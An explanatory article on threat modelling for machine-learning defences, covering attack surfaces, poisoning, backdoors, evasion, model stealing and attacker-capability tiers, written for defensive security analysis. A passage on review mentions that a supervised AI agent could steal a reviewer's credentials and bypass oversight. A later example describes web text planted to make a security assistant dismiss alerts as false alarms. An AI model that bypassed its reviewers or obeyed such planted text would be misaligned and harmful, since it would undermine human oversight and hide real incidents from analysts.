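# Threat modelling for machine-learning defences: attack surface and attacker behaviour

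## What a threat model is and why a machine-learning defence needs two halves

A threat model is an explicit statement of who may attack a system, with what aims, abilities, knowledge and points of entry. Security engineers write one to decide what to protect and against whom, since protecting everything is impractical. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a page by fifteen practitioners, reduces the exercise to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the result was good enough. According to OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a page from a non-profit foundation for software security, the usual product is a ranked list of security improvements.

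Threat modelling also applies to machine-learning defences. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A machine-learning defence is either a defensive system that relies on a learned model or a measure that protects one from attack. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, card-fraud detectors, content moderation and the safeguards around language models. An attacker is any person, group or software agent that tries to make the defence fail.

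For these defences a threat model also fixes what a test result means. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, either no experiment can contradict the designer's claims or almost any experiment can. Suppose a designer claims that an image classifier withstands any change to a picture with an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) of at most 1.5. An attack that fools the classifier by changing many pixels by less than 0.1 each, with a total L2 norm above 1.5, is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim. Readers also cannot compare results across threat models. For example, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that make models run slowly, covers settings from public interfaces to hardware faults, and their slowdown figures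 have no common scale.

### How a learned detector works, and how attackers make it fail

A phishing detector identifies fake login pages that collect passwords. Its builders gather many thousands of web pages that people have labelled as phishing or legitimate. They turn each page into a list of numbers, or features, such as the age of the domain, whether there is a password field, and how closely the logo resembles a known bank's. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. When a user later opens a new page, the software extracts the same features and the model computes a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The browser blocks any page that scores above a threshold the operator has set, say 0.80. A lower threshold would catch more phishing pages but also block more legitimate ones.

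The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can put something into a system, observe it or change it. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) finds these points by following the data. A system collects raw input, turns it into features, runs the model and passes the output to something that acts on it. An attacker may interfere at any of those stages, or earlier, while the builders are gathering training data. The threshold matters as well, because an attacker can get a page past the phishing detector by lowering its score from 0.93 to 0.79, without making the page look honest.

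The main attacks on learned models have settled names, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a taxonomy of them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A fraudster replaces the words "sign in to your bank" with a picture of those words, and the detector's text features no longer register them.
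- Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, give the example of someone who submits an antivirus product as malware, so that detectors learn to block it.
- A backdoor is a hidden trigger, which an attacker often plants by poisoning. The fraudster gets pages with an odd footer into the training set under the label "legitimate", and later any phishing page with that footer passes.
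- Model stealing, or model extraction, means rebuilding a model from its answers. The fraudster submits thousands of pages, records the verdicts and trains a private copy.
- Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. In membership inference, for instance, an outsider works out whether a certain company's internal login page was among the examples.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an early demonstration of poisoning against SpamBayes, a spam filter that people actually used. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the word scores into a message score and compares that with two thresholds to label each message spam, legitimate or unsure. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. Once the filter trains on them as spam, the spam score of every word in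 the dictionary rises, and ordinary mail starts to disappear from the inbox. In a test with 10,000 initial training messages, a small percentage of attack emails did great damage.

Papernot and colleagues cite a proof that if an attacker can alter a fraction β of the training examples, a learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε only if β ≤ ε/(1+ε). To guarantee an error rate of 10%, for example, the attacker must control no more than about 9% of the data. This is a worst-case bound, so a real attacker with that share may do less harm.

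Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker with white-box access knows a model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access sees at most the model's answers to inputs. Each input that an attacker submits to learn from the response is a query. Many attackers fall in between, such as one who knows which features a detector uses but not how it weighs them. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a defence that holds against a white-box attacker should also hold against a black-box one, but the reverse does not follow. How much access attackers have in practice is an empirical question.

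### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave an early scheme for sorting such attacks along three axes. Influence separates attacks that alter the training process from attacks that only probe or exploit the finished model. Specificity runs from targeted (getting one particular page through) to indiscriminate (getting any page through). The security violation concerns either integrity, when harmful items pass as harmless, or availability, when so many errors occur that the system becomes useless. Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third violation. An analyst can sort attacks with these axes but learns rather little about the attacker from them.

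The standard description of an attacker now covers goal, knowledge and capability. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) sets these out in detail. It defines the goal as a quantity the attacker tries to maximise, such as the share of malicious items that get past the classifier. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the classifier. Capability is the attacker's control over training and test data, including which features the attacker can change without ruining the attack. For example, a phishing page that no longer resembles the bank's site will pass the detector but won't deceive its targets. If the analyst also assumes that the attacker acts rationally, they can derive the best available attack and test the classifier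 against it. This assumption makes the calculation possible, but it excludes much real behaviour, such as giving up early, copying a method that worked last month, or making mistakes.

Papernot and colleagues kept goals and capabilities and added the attack surface separately. They compare an insider who has a network's intrusion-detection model with an eavesdropper who has only recordings of the traffic. The attack surface is the same for both, but the insider is strictly stronger. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) examines the attacker's knowledge in more detail. FAIL stands for four dimensions (features, algorithm, training instances, and leverage over the features), and the paper checks published attacks for limits that their designers forgot to state. The description of one well-known evasion attack clearly stated what the attacker knew about the model but not what the attacker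 knew about the features.

By 2026 the lists had become longer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey on models that predict the consequences of actions, describes attackers along six dimensions. So does *WAPP* (2026), which concerns a web firewall that learns its rules from live traffic. The table sorts the dimensions by whether they mostly concern the attacker's access to the system or the attacker's conduct.

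| Scheme | Access to the system | Attacker's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | influence | specificity, security violation |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2014 | knowledge, capability | goal |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | attack surface, capabilities | goals |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | lifecycle phase, access surface, knowledge, capability and budget | objective, persistence and adaptivity |
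| *WAPP*, 2026 | knowledge | goal, volume and sources, timing, payload skill, adaptation |

Some entries could go in either column. For example, "Capability and budget" covers both permission to write to a system and the number of queries an attacker can make. Even so, the right-hand column has gained entries, at least in these two recent schemes, partly because attacks can unfold over time. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that an attacker can plant text in an AI agent's long-term memory weeks before it has any effect. A description of a single input and output would leave this out.

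### What general security methods contribute

Security engineers had methods for listing threats before they had to defend learned models. STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced in 1999, is a checklist of six categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An analyst draws the system as components and data flows and checks each part against the categories. Marshall and colleagues extend this approach to learned models by matching each attack to a traditional one. They compare targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege, since the attacker controls what the model does. They class flooding administrators with false alarms as a temporary denial of service, and reconstructing private training data from a model's outputs as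 information disclosure. Some of the matches are loose. They liken targeted poisoning to a compromised machine on which the attacker persists, and they treat membership inference as a matter for privacy staff, outside security.

Attack trees, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, start with an attacker's goal at the root and branch into ways of reaching it. The goal "get a fake payroll page in front of an employee" might branch into evading the detector, getting the page onto a list of exempt sites, or texting the link to a phone that the detector doesn't cover. The analyst can write a cost beside each final branch and look for the cheapest route.

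The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and action on the objective. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a much more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, and under each tactic the techniques that investigators have seen in real intrusions. ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI-enabled systems. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists ATLAS among the tools that make research on AI threats usable by practitioners, and warns that much of this research considers only the model, while an attacker can do damage through the workflow around it.

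STRIDE describes systems, and an analyst can complete its checklist without considering who might attack. Attack trees also mostly describe systems, although the root is an attacker's goal and the costs depend on who the attacker is. The Kill Chain, ATT&CK and ATLAS record what attackers do, but an analyst can't learn from a list of techniques how much an attacker is willing to spend or when that attacker would move on to an easier victim. That requires a description of the attackers themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws on several sources, including the Kill Chain, to build one with attributes such as skill, money and time.

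### Why neither half is enough

Two attackers can have the same access to the phishing detector and behave differently. Both can publish web pages and open them in an ordinary browser to see whether the detector blocks them. If the detector misses 2% of phishing pages, a bulk fraudster can publish 10,000 pages without testing any and expect about 200 to get through. A targeted attacker who wants the password of one company's finance director needs a single page to work, and a 2% chance is too low, so this attacker tests variants in private first. If each variant has an independent 2% chance of passing (a simplification), it takes 1/0.02 = 50 attempts on average to find one that passes.

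The operator can make only one improvement. Forcing a delay between tests, which Marshall and colleagues recommend against attackers who work by repeated attempts, slows the targeted attacker but does not affect the bulk fraudster. Halving the miss rate to 1% cuts the fraudster's surviving pages from 200 to 100, but the targeted attacker then needs 100 attempts instead of 50, which may take only another afternoon. If the operator's threat model covers only entry points, access and knowledge, the two attackers look the same in it, and the operator has no basis for choosing between the improvements.

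Huang and colleagues similarly suggest two people who might want to make a spam filter such as SpamBayes discard legitimate mail. A spammer hopes that annoyed users will switch the filter off and see the advertisements, while an unscrupulous business owner wants a competitor to miss customers' orders. The dictionary attack works well for the spammer. The business owner would do better to guess the words in a typical customer's order and send only those, which is a separate attack they also tested.

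Knowing an attacker's motive without their access is also not enough to choose a defence, because the same motive can lead to attacks that need different defences. A fraudster who only wants money and can only publish pages will try evasion. If the operator retrains the detector on user reports, the same fraudster can open a few hundred accounts and poison the training data by reporting phishing pages as safe. If the model ships inside an app, they may be able to extract it, as Papernot and colleagues warn for models on smartphones, and then test pages offline, where the operator can't slow them down by delaying queries.

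Putting both halves into one document doesn't necessarily connect them. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists the motives, goals, skills and equipment of attackers ranging from hobbyists to state-sponsored groups, and then defines the technical attacks. But its scoring method uses the importance of an organisation's assets and the state of its protections, and leaves out the attacker. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, comes closer to connecting them. It describes each threat in a single record with four fields: the actor, the surface on which the actor operates, the capability they use and the goal they pursue. Such a record can still go out of date. *SHERLOC* (2026) criticises defences that assume one fixed attacker, because an attacker's knowledge, abilities and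 aims may be unknown to the defender and may change while the defence is in use.

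## Finding the ways into the system

To find where an attacker could get in, an analyst diagrams the whole system, marks who can observe or change each part, and then lists the attacks that each kind of access permits.

### Drawing the system

Analysts usually draw the system as a data flow diagram, whose conventions Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. A rectangle stands for something outside the system, such as a user, and a circle for a process. A double circle is a group of processes that the analyst can draw in detail on another sheet. Labelled arrows show what data moves where, and two parallel lines mark a data store. Dashed lines mark privilege boundaries, where people and programs on one side have more rights than those on the other, for example to write data or run software. Arrows that cross a dashed line deserve the closest look, because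 someone with few rights can use them to send data to a part of the system with more.

The drawing of the phishing detector starts with its sources of web pages, which are a crawler, users who press a report button, and a commercial list of known phishing sites. Contractors label the pages. Training software, much of it open source, fits the model to the labelled pages, and another company's logo recogniser supplies one of the features. The finished model runs on the operator's servers, and users' browsers send it pages and act on its verdicts. The threshold of 0.80 and a list of exempt sites that the model never scores involve no learning. Reviewers handle appeals from site owners whose pages the detector has blocked, and their decisions go back into the training data.

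The analyst then writes beside each part who can change it and who can see it. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles an attacker might hold, which makes a good checklist. Data owners produce the raw data and data providers collect and process it, and either can add poisoned examples. A code provider can hide malicious code in a training library, and a model provider can publish a pre-trained model with a backdoor. The model's trainer, its owner and the service provider that runs it can tamper with it directly. A client can only send inputs and read answers, but that is enough for evasion, model stealing and several privacy attacks. One person may hold more than one role. The fraudster is a client of the phishing detector and also a data owner, because the crawler collects the fraudster's pages for the next round of training.

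| Part of the phishing detector | Outsiders who can change it | What outsiders can see | Attacks this permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | anyone who can publish a page | the pages | poisoning, backdoors |
| User reports | anyone with an account | nothing | poisoning with false reports |
| Labels | the contractors | the pages they label | poisoning, backdoors, leaks of training data |
| Bought-in logo recogniser | its maker | a working copy, if they buy one | backdoors, evasion rehearsed on the copy |
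| Open-source training library | its maintainers and contributors | the code | backdoors |
| Running model | nobody | verdicts on pages they submit | evasion, model stealing, membership inference |
| Exempt list | nobody directly | which sites always get through, by testing | hosting a page on an exempt site |
| Appeals desk | site owners, through what they submit | the decision | deceiving reviewers, poisoning |

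The logo recogniser is easy to overlook. The operator can't check how its maker trained it, and a fraudster who buys the same product can test attacks on their own copy, even though the detector stays on the operator's servers.

Attacks also differ in the minimum access they need. In Duddu and colleagues' comparison, a client can attempt evasion with a single submission and no knowledge of the model's internals. Model stealing takes more queries, but a client can collect the data needed to copy the model by using the service normally and keeping the answers. Because this need not break any of the service's rules, a control that only catches misbehaviour may miss the theft. A poisoner needs write access to the training data but may never query the model.

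### Working through the assets one at a time

A table like this depends on the analyst thinking of the right attacks. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) offers a more methodical approach by adapting the STRIDE checklist to learned models. The analyst goes through the system's assets, the things it produces or relies on, and asks how each could fail. Some of these failures are not obvious. For example, many builders keep aside a set of labelled examples, called validation data, to check the model during training, and stop training once the error on this set starts to rise. Changing even one validation example may cause a false rise and end the training early.

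The analyst then asks which of six security properties the failure would break. Each property corresponds to one STRIDE category: spoofing breaks authenticity, tampering breaks integrity, repudiation breaks non-repudiation, information disclosure breaks confidentiality, denial of service breaks availability, and elevation of privilege breaks authorisation. Mauri and Damiani redefine these properties for learned models. For instance, a model is available only if it produces useful outputs that an observer could clearly distinguish from random noise. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes would therefore arguably count as denial of service, even though the filter keeps running.

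Confidentiality has the most exact definition. Let F be a model trained on the training set f, and let F′ be a model trained on f − {e} + {r}, where a random example r replaces one example e. F is confidential if an outsider observing it in use can infer no more about e than one observing F′. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fail this test completely. They give each new item the label of the most similar training example, so anyone who receives the model also receives the training set.

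The worked case comes from Lightsource, a European renewable-energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. Sensors at the power stations send readings to a data logger, a card that signs them digitally. The company's computers receive the readings, label them and stream the result to a separate platform, TOREADOR, which trains the model. The asset to examine is this stream of training data.

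Labelled data needs authenticity and integrity, so the threats to check are spoofing and tampering. In spoofing, an attacker poses as TOREADOR to the company, or as the company to TOREADOR, perhaps with a stolen password. The analyst draws a small attack tree for tampering. The attacker could inject readings that never came from the company, or flip the labels on genuine readings. Because the loggers sign every reading, the analyst can cross out injection. Label flipping stays on the tree because the company attaches the labels after the loggers have signed, so the signatures don't protect them.

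An analyst who had noted only that the data is signed would probably have missed this. The same question applies to the phishing detector, where labels come from contractors and user reports, and signing the pages would protect neither set of labels.

STRIDE-AI fits some attacks better than others. It defines integrity as protection against changes by unauthorised third parties, and authorisation as a rule that only authorised parties may submit inputs. Both definitions make sense for a solar company's private data. But a fraudster is free to edit their own phishing page, and a detector for the open web has to accept input from anyone, so this kind of evasion breaks neither property as defined. Mauri and Damiani do list disguised inputs among the attacks on raw data, but an analyst who worked strictly from the definitions could overlook the main attack a phishing detector has to withstand.

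### Reviewers as a point of entry

Operators often add human reviewers as a safeguard, and a system diagram that omits them will miss several connections. Ditz and colleagues apply STRIDE to human oversight of an AI system, treating it as a computer application. In their diagram, the reviewers have more connections than any other part. They receive monitoring data from the AI system, reports from users, guidelines from an advisory board and instructions from managers, and they can correct the system or shut it down. Since reviewers have more rights than the model, an attacker who takes over a reviewer's account may gain much more than one who fools the model once.

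To the usual list of things worth protecting, Ditz and colleagues add four conditions that earlier research on oversight had identified. Reviewers must understand the system, be able to intervene, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. An attacker can undermine any of these:

- Tampering with the model or its training data leaves reviewers with a false idea of how it behaves.
- Flooding their tools or network with traffic can stop them from stepping in.
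- Someone who steals a reviewer's login acts in the reviewer's name, and threats can have much the same effect.
- Bribery changes what the reviewer wants.

Some of these attacks involve no machine learning, so an analyst who studies only the model would miss them. Ditz and colleagues also count the supervised system as a possible attacker, since an AI agent with the right tools might obtain a reviewer's credentials and bypass the review.

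Their analysis is theoretical and based on an abstract diagram rather than a working system, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. They offer their countermeasures, such as software that watches the network for signs of a break-in, as a minimum.

Reviewers matter more when a defence learns from their decisions. If an appeal to the phishing detector's operator succeeds, the page comes off the block list and also enters the training data as legitimate. One misled reviewer can affect how the model treats similar pages later. The operator could reduce this risk by keeping successful appeals out of the training data until a second person has checked them.

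### Writing the access down

Once the analyst knows the ways in, they need a precise way to describe what a particular attacker can do with them. The label "black-box" is too coarse, since it covers both a person who sees one verdict and a person who sees exact scores for a million inputs. Duddu and colleagues replace it with a tuple, an ordered list of seven entries:

threat model = (objective, role, capability, optimisation, knowledge of the model, interaction, knowledge of the data)

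The objective is the attack, such as evasion, and the role is one of the eight in the checklist.

- **Capability** is either honest-but-curious, for an attacker who follows the rules and uses whatever they see, or malicious, for one who may do anything.
- **Optimisation** records whether the attacker adjusts later queries in the light of earlier answers.
- **Knowledge of the model** runs from no access through black-box and grey-box (knowing the architecture but not the parameters) to white-box. For black-box and grey-box attackers it also records what comes back: a bare label, the top few scores or all of them.
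- **Interaction** is the number of queries: none, one, a fixed number k, or no limit.
- **Knowledge of the data** covers how far the attacker's own examples overlap with the training set, and whether the attacker has correct answers to test against.

An attacker who wants the finance director's password might test phishing pages in private until one passes. If each failure guides the next attempt, the entry would read: evasion, client, malicious, adaptive, black-box with labels only, k queries, no overlap but correct answers known. The attacker is "adaptive" in the sense of learning from earlier attempts, but machine-learning papers more often use the word for an attacker who studies a particular defence and changes method to suit it. Duddu and colleagues assume by default that attackers know the defence, and call those who don't naive.

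The tuple is particularly useful for working out what attackers could gain by cooperating. An attacker who tries many inputs to evade a model usually throws away the failed attempts. Another attacker who wants to copy the model could use those inputs and the model's answers, so the two might trade them or share the cost of the queries.

Duddu and colleagues tested several such combinations. In one, an attacker tried to tell whether 45% or 55% of the people in a training set of celebrity photographs were men. This attack relies on imitation models that the attacker trains to behave like the target. With imitations trained independently, the attacker guessed correctly 70% of the time on average, though results varied widely between runs. With imitations copied from the target by model stealing, the figure was 98% or 99%. When the attacker had to distinguish 47.5% from 52.5%, model stealing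 raised accuracy from 55%, close to chance, to at least 96.5%.

Cooperation doesn't always help attackers. In experiments, poisoning the target before stealing it mostly produced copies that matched it less closely. Even so, a defender who limits queries per account is assuming that account holders act alone.

The tuple suits an attacker who sends inputs to a model, but it fits less well when an application reads material from many places, because the attacker may never send a query. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, published in July 2026, recommends that threat models list influence capabilities, the ways an attacker can shape what the AI component takes in. A member of the public can write prompts and upload files. A remote attacker can put text into web pages, email headers and log entries that the system later reads. An insider can edit the knowledge base, the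 labels or the feedback the system learns from. A supplier can alter a data set or a plug-in, and someone physically present can change what a camera or microphone picks up.

The paper's main example is a hypothetical assistant for a security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's security alerts. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up suspicious websites and recommends how urgently analysts should respond. The attacker has no login and can't see the assistant's instructions or change the model, but controls a website connected with the intrusion and places text on it telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant treats that text as an instruction instead of as evidence, a serious incident may never reach a human analyst. A tester who looked only for stolen credentials or altered files would find nothing wrong. The example doesn't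 show how often real assistants would follow such text.

The ways an attacker can influence the system also have to match how the operator runs it. The threat model should include changes to the model's parameters only if the attacker could have broken into the place that stores them, and text planted on a web page if the system routinely reads the web.

An analyst can use both notations together. For the security assistant, the influence capability is that an outsider can place text on a page the assistant will read. The tuple's knowledge and interaction entries add that this outsider sees none of the assistant's answers and may get only one attempt per incident, which makes them a much weaker attacker than someone who can practise attacks on the assistant all day.

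### How much access outsiders had in 2023

An analyst can inspect one system to find out what access an attacker would have, but judging whether researchers study realistic attackers requires figures from many organisations. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) collected such figures with an anonymous questionnaire. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, they recruited 271 people who worked with AI in industry, so the results reflect that period.

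In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could submit queries and see the outputs, and in 25.1% they had no access at all. In another 7.4% they could submit queries but not see the outputs. Outsiders had access to everything, including the training data and the model's parameters, in only 1.8% of cases. The share of respondents who left at least one of the relevant questions blank was also 25.1%.

Grosse and colleagues then checked how many of the systems met the conditions for each kind of attack.

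| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | submit inputs, know the parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | submit inputs, see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | submit inputs, see outputs | 37.3% |
| Backdoor through the training data | reach the training data, submit inputs | 4.7% |

Few organisations gave outsiders direct access to their training data, but many trained on data that outsiders had helped to write. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, while 47% took none. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model without access to the organisation's own data.

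Researchers had mostly assumed that poisoning attackers could alter a larger share of the training data than many survey respondents took from public sources. Grosse and colleagues drew on a review of 16 poisoning papers, of which 13 let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data and three allowed more. They estimated that fewer than 10.7% of respondents took 10–30% of their data from public sources, while 30.3% took none and 20.4% took less than a tenth.

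The share of public data is an upper limit on what one outsider could alter. Nobody controls the whole web, so most real attackers can probably alter less than these figures suggest. But an attack designed to alter 10% of the data also works against an organisation that takes half its data from public sources, and up to 30% of respondents took more than 30% from such sources.

Query limits tended to be either very low or absent. Outsiders couldn't submit any queries in 36.5% of cases, could submit fewer than 100 in about 15.5%, and could submit as many as they liked in about another 15.5%. Only 4.8% of respondents set the limit between 100 and 1,000, 7.4% between 1,000 and 100,000, and 1.1% higher. The rest didn't answer. Yet eight of the 11 black-box evasion methods in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries.

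The number of systems an attack can run against again depends on how many operators allow at least as many queries as it needs. An attack that takes 1,000 queries could run against roughly 24% of the systems (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.5), and one that takes a few dozen could run against at most 44%. Reducing the number of queries needed would therefore let attacks run against considerably more systems, but many of the remaining systems accepted no outside queries at all.

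Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on other factors, such as the business model or the application.

People who answered the survey reported on their own systems and could describe only the channels they knew about, so real access may have been wider. Seventy of the 271 respondents answered only part of the questionnaire, and more than three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI practitioners.

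The questionnaire also classed clients, along with employees, as people inside the company, and used "third party" to mean anyone at all. An attacker can often become a client by opening an account, so the figures probably understate what a determined attacker could reach.

The results are a poor guide to applications built on language models. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Their access figures also concern queries that outsiders submit, but an agent may read web pages, emails and files that nobody submitted to it. An organisation could truthfully have reported that it accepts no outside queries while running a security assistant that anyone with a website can influence.

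## Describing what attackers are able to do

Access limits what an attacker can attempt, but many attackers can do far less than their access allows. Anyone can open accounts with the phishing detector's operator and file false reports. To shift the model, an attacker also needs many accounts, some idea of how the operator uses the reports, and the patience to wait for the next round of training. An attacker profile describes one kind of attacker, covering skill, knowledge, organisation, money, time and motive. All of these except motive are abilities, which analysts usually grade in tiers.

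### Six attributes of an attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's June 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, grades attackers on six attributes. It covers people who might use an AI model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out serious cyberattacks. Zhang wrote it chiefly for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, these developers can't monitor use or withdraw the model, and a skilled user can train its safeguards away. They therefore have to decide beforehand which attackers to worry about, and catalogues of past attacks such as ATT&CK are little help with people who haven't attacked yet.

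| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | prompts a model through existing interfaces | runs their own copy of a model | builds software around models | alters a model's parameters | makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge | none | knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | some expertise, can plan an approach | works and solves problems independently | intuitive mastery |
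| Organisational capacity | 1–4 people who do everything | about 4–12, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institutional knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure | what the public can get | restricted resources, such as a university laboratory | their own purpose-built facilities | large-scale facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | over $10 million |
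| Time horizon | under 24 hours | 1 day–1 week | 1 week–1 month | 1–6 months | over 6 months |

An attacker's infrastructure is what they already have, and their financial capacity determines what else they could buy. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field in which they want to do harm, such as microbiology.

A profile gives each attribute one tier, or a range where the analyst is unsure. Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, which makes 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. James Zhang describes two of them. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone for several months, with a university laboratory and almost no money. The other is a gang of five criminals who want a quick profit. They have moderate funds and know AI tools fairly well, but know little about their targets.

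A developer might call both a student trained in biology and a gang "moderately capable", but the student would want a model's help with planning, while the gang would want information about its targets. To find out whether a model helps such a student, the developer should recruit people with real training in biology, not second-year undergraduates.

The two examples also suggest that the tiers are hard to apply. The student gets the second tier for technical sophistication, which means running one's own copy of a model, but is described as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is the first tier. The gang gets the third tier for infrastructure, which means owning it, but the gang rents its infrastructure. If the designer of the tiers has this trouble, two analysts working separately will probably disagree often.

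### The evidence behind the tiers

The tiers for organisational capacity are based on Joshua Kilberg's typology of terrorist groups. Kilberg sorted groups into four structures by whether they have a leader, specialised members and a central command, and applied this scheme to 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database, covering 1970 to 2007. Each tier in the taxonomy adds one such property to the tier below. The fifth tier, which has no counterpart in Kilberg's scheme, adds knowledge that survives the departure of any one member. Other research has linked the size and connectedness of terrorist organisations to how many people they kill, which is a reason to include organisational capacity in the taxonomy. But Kilberg's data stop in 2007 and cover only terrorists, so the structures may not fit online criminals who buy services from strangers.

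The main source for money is a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The rest of the scale comes from individual cases. The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 cost at most about $75. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. James Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because so few cases reach it. More generally, these figures measure what attackers spent, while the attribute is meant to capture what they could have spent, so they may understate the means of someone with $500,000 who chose a $5,000 plot.

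The American Terrorism Study, one of two data sets behind the time tiers, contains 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5% of those plots took less than a day to plan, one in five took up to ten days, and 98% ended within three years. The taxonomy is inconsistent about the middle half of cases. It gives their range as 20 to about 95 days, but sets the quartile boundaries at 20, 95 and 285 days, which would put the middle half between 20 and 285.

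The second data set comes from the security company Mandiant, which measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. In 2025 the median was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted up to a week, and about 12% lasted more than six months. James Zhang acknowledges that one source covers preparation and the other covers the attack itself, and treats both as rough guides. Dwell time also depends on how quickly defenders spot an intruder, so a short dwell time may be weak evidence of how patient the intruder was.

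### One scale or several

The tiers for technical sophistication adapt an older scale for people who break into computers. OASIS Open (2025), a standards body, publishes STIX 2.1, a common format in which organisations exchange information about attacks. Its scale has seven levels:

- **None:** runs tools without understanding them and can't launch a targeted attack.
- **Minimal:** uses well-known scripts against known weaknesses.
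- **Intermediate:** uses attack toolkits proficiently and plans how to carry out the attack.
- **Advanced:** writes new tools, but for weaknesses that other people found.
- **Expert:** finds and attacks unknown weaknesses.
- **Innovator:** develops new kinds of attack, typically in a well-funded professional team.
- **Strategic:** a state that can plant weaknesses in products during design or manufacture.

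STIX deliberately rates an attacker's skill separately from their resources, since a highly skilled attacker may have no money and an unskilled one may have the backing of a crime ring. However, the top two skill levels, those above "expert", also describe teams and governments, so a highly skilled attacker who works alone without funding doesn't fit them well.

STIX has separate lists for motives and for the roles people play in an attack, such as writing the malware, running the servers or paying for it all. A fraudster who can't write code may hire someone who can, so any grade for skill should cover the skills an attacker can buy.

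RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, defined five levels of operational capacity in its work on protecting model weights (a model's learned parameters) from theft. It deliberately combined skill and resources in these levels, each of which describes roughly the most an operation could use.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
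| 1. Amateur attempts | one, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | no infrastructure or access |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal attack infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
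| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A single scale is easier to use when choosing defences because each RAND level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. A defence that stops level 3 should also stop levels 1 and 2. With six separate attributes, one attacker is certainly at least as able as another only if their tier is at least as high on every attribute. The graduate student has more time and knowledge than the criminal gang, while the gang has more money and better infrastructure. Neither ranks above the other, and a defence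 that stops one may not stop the other.

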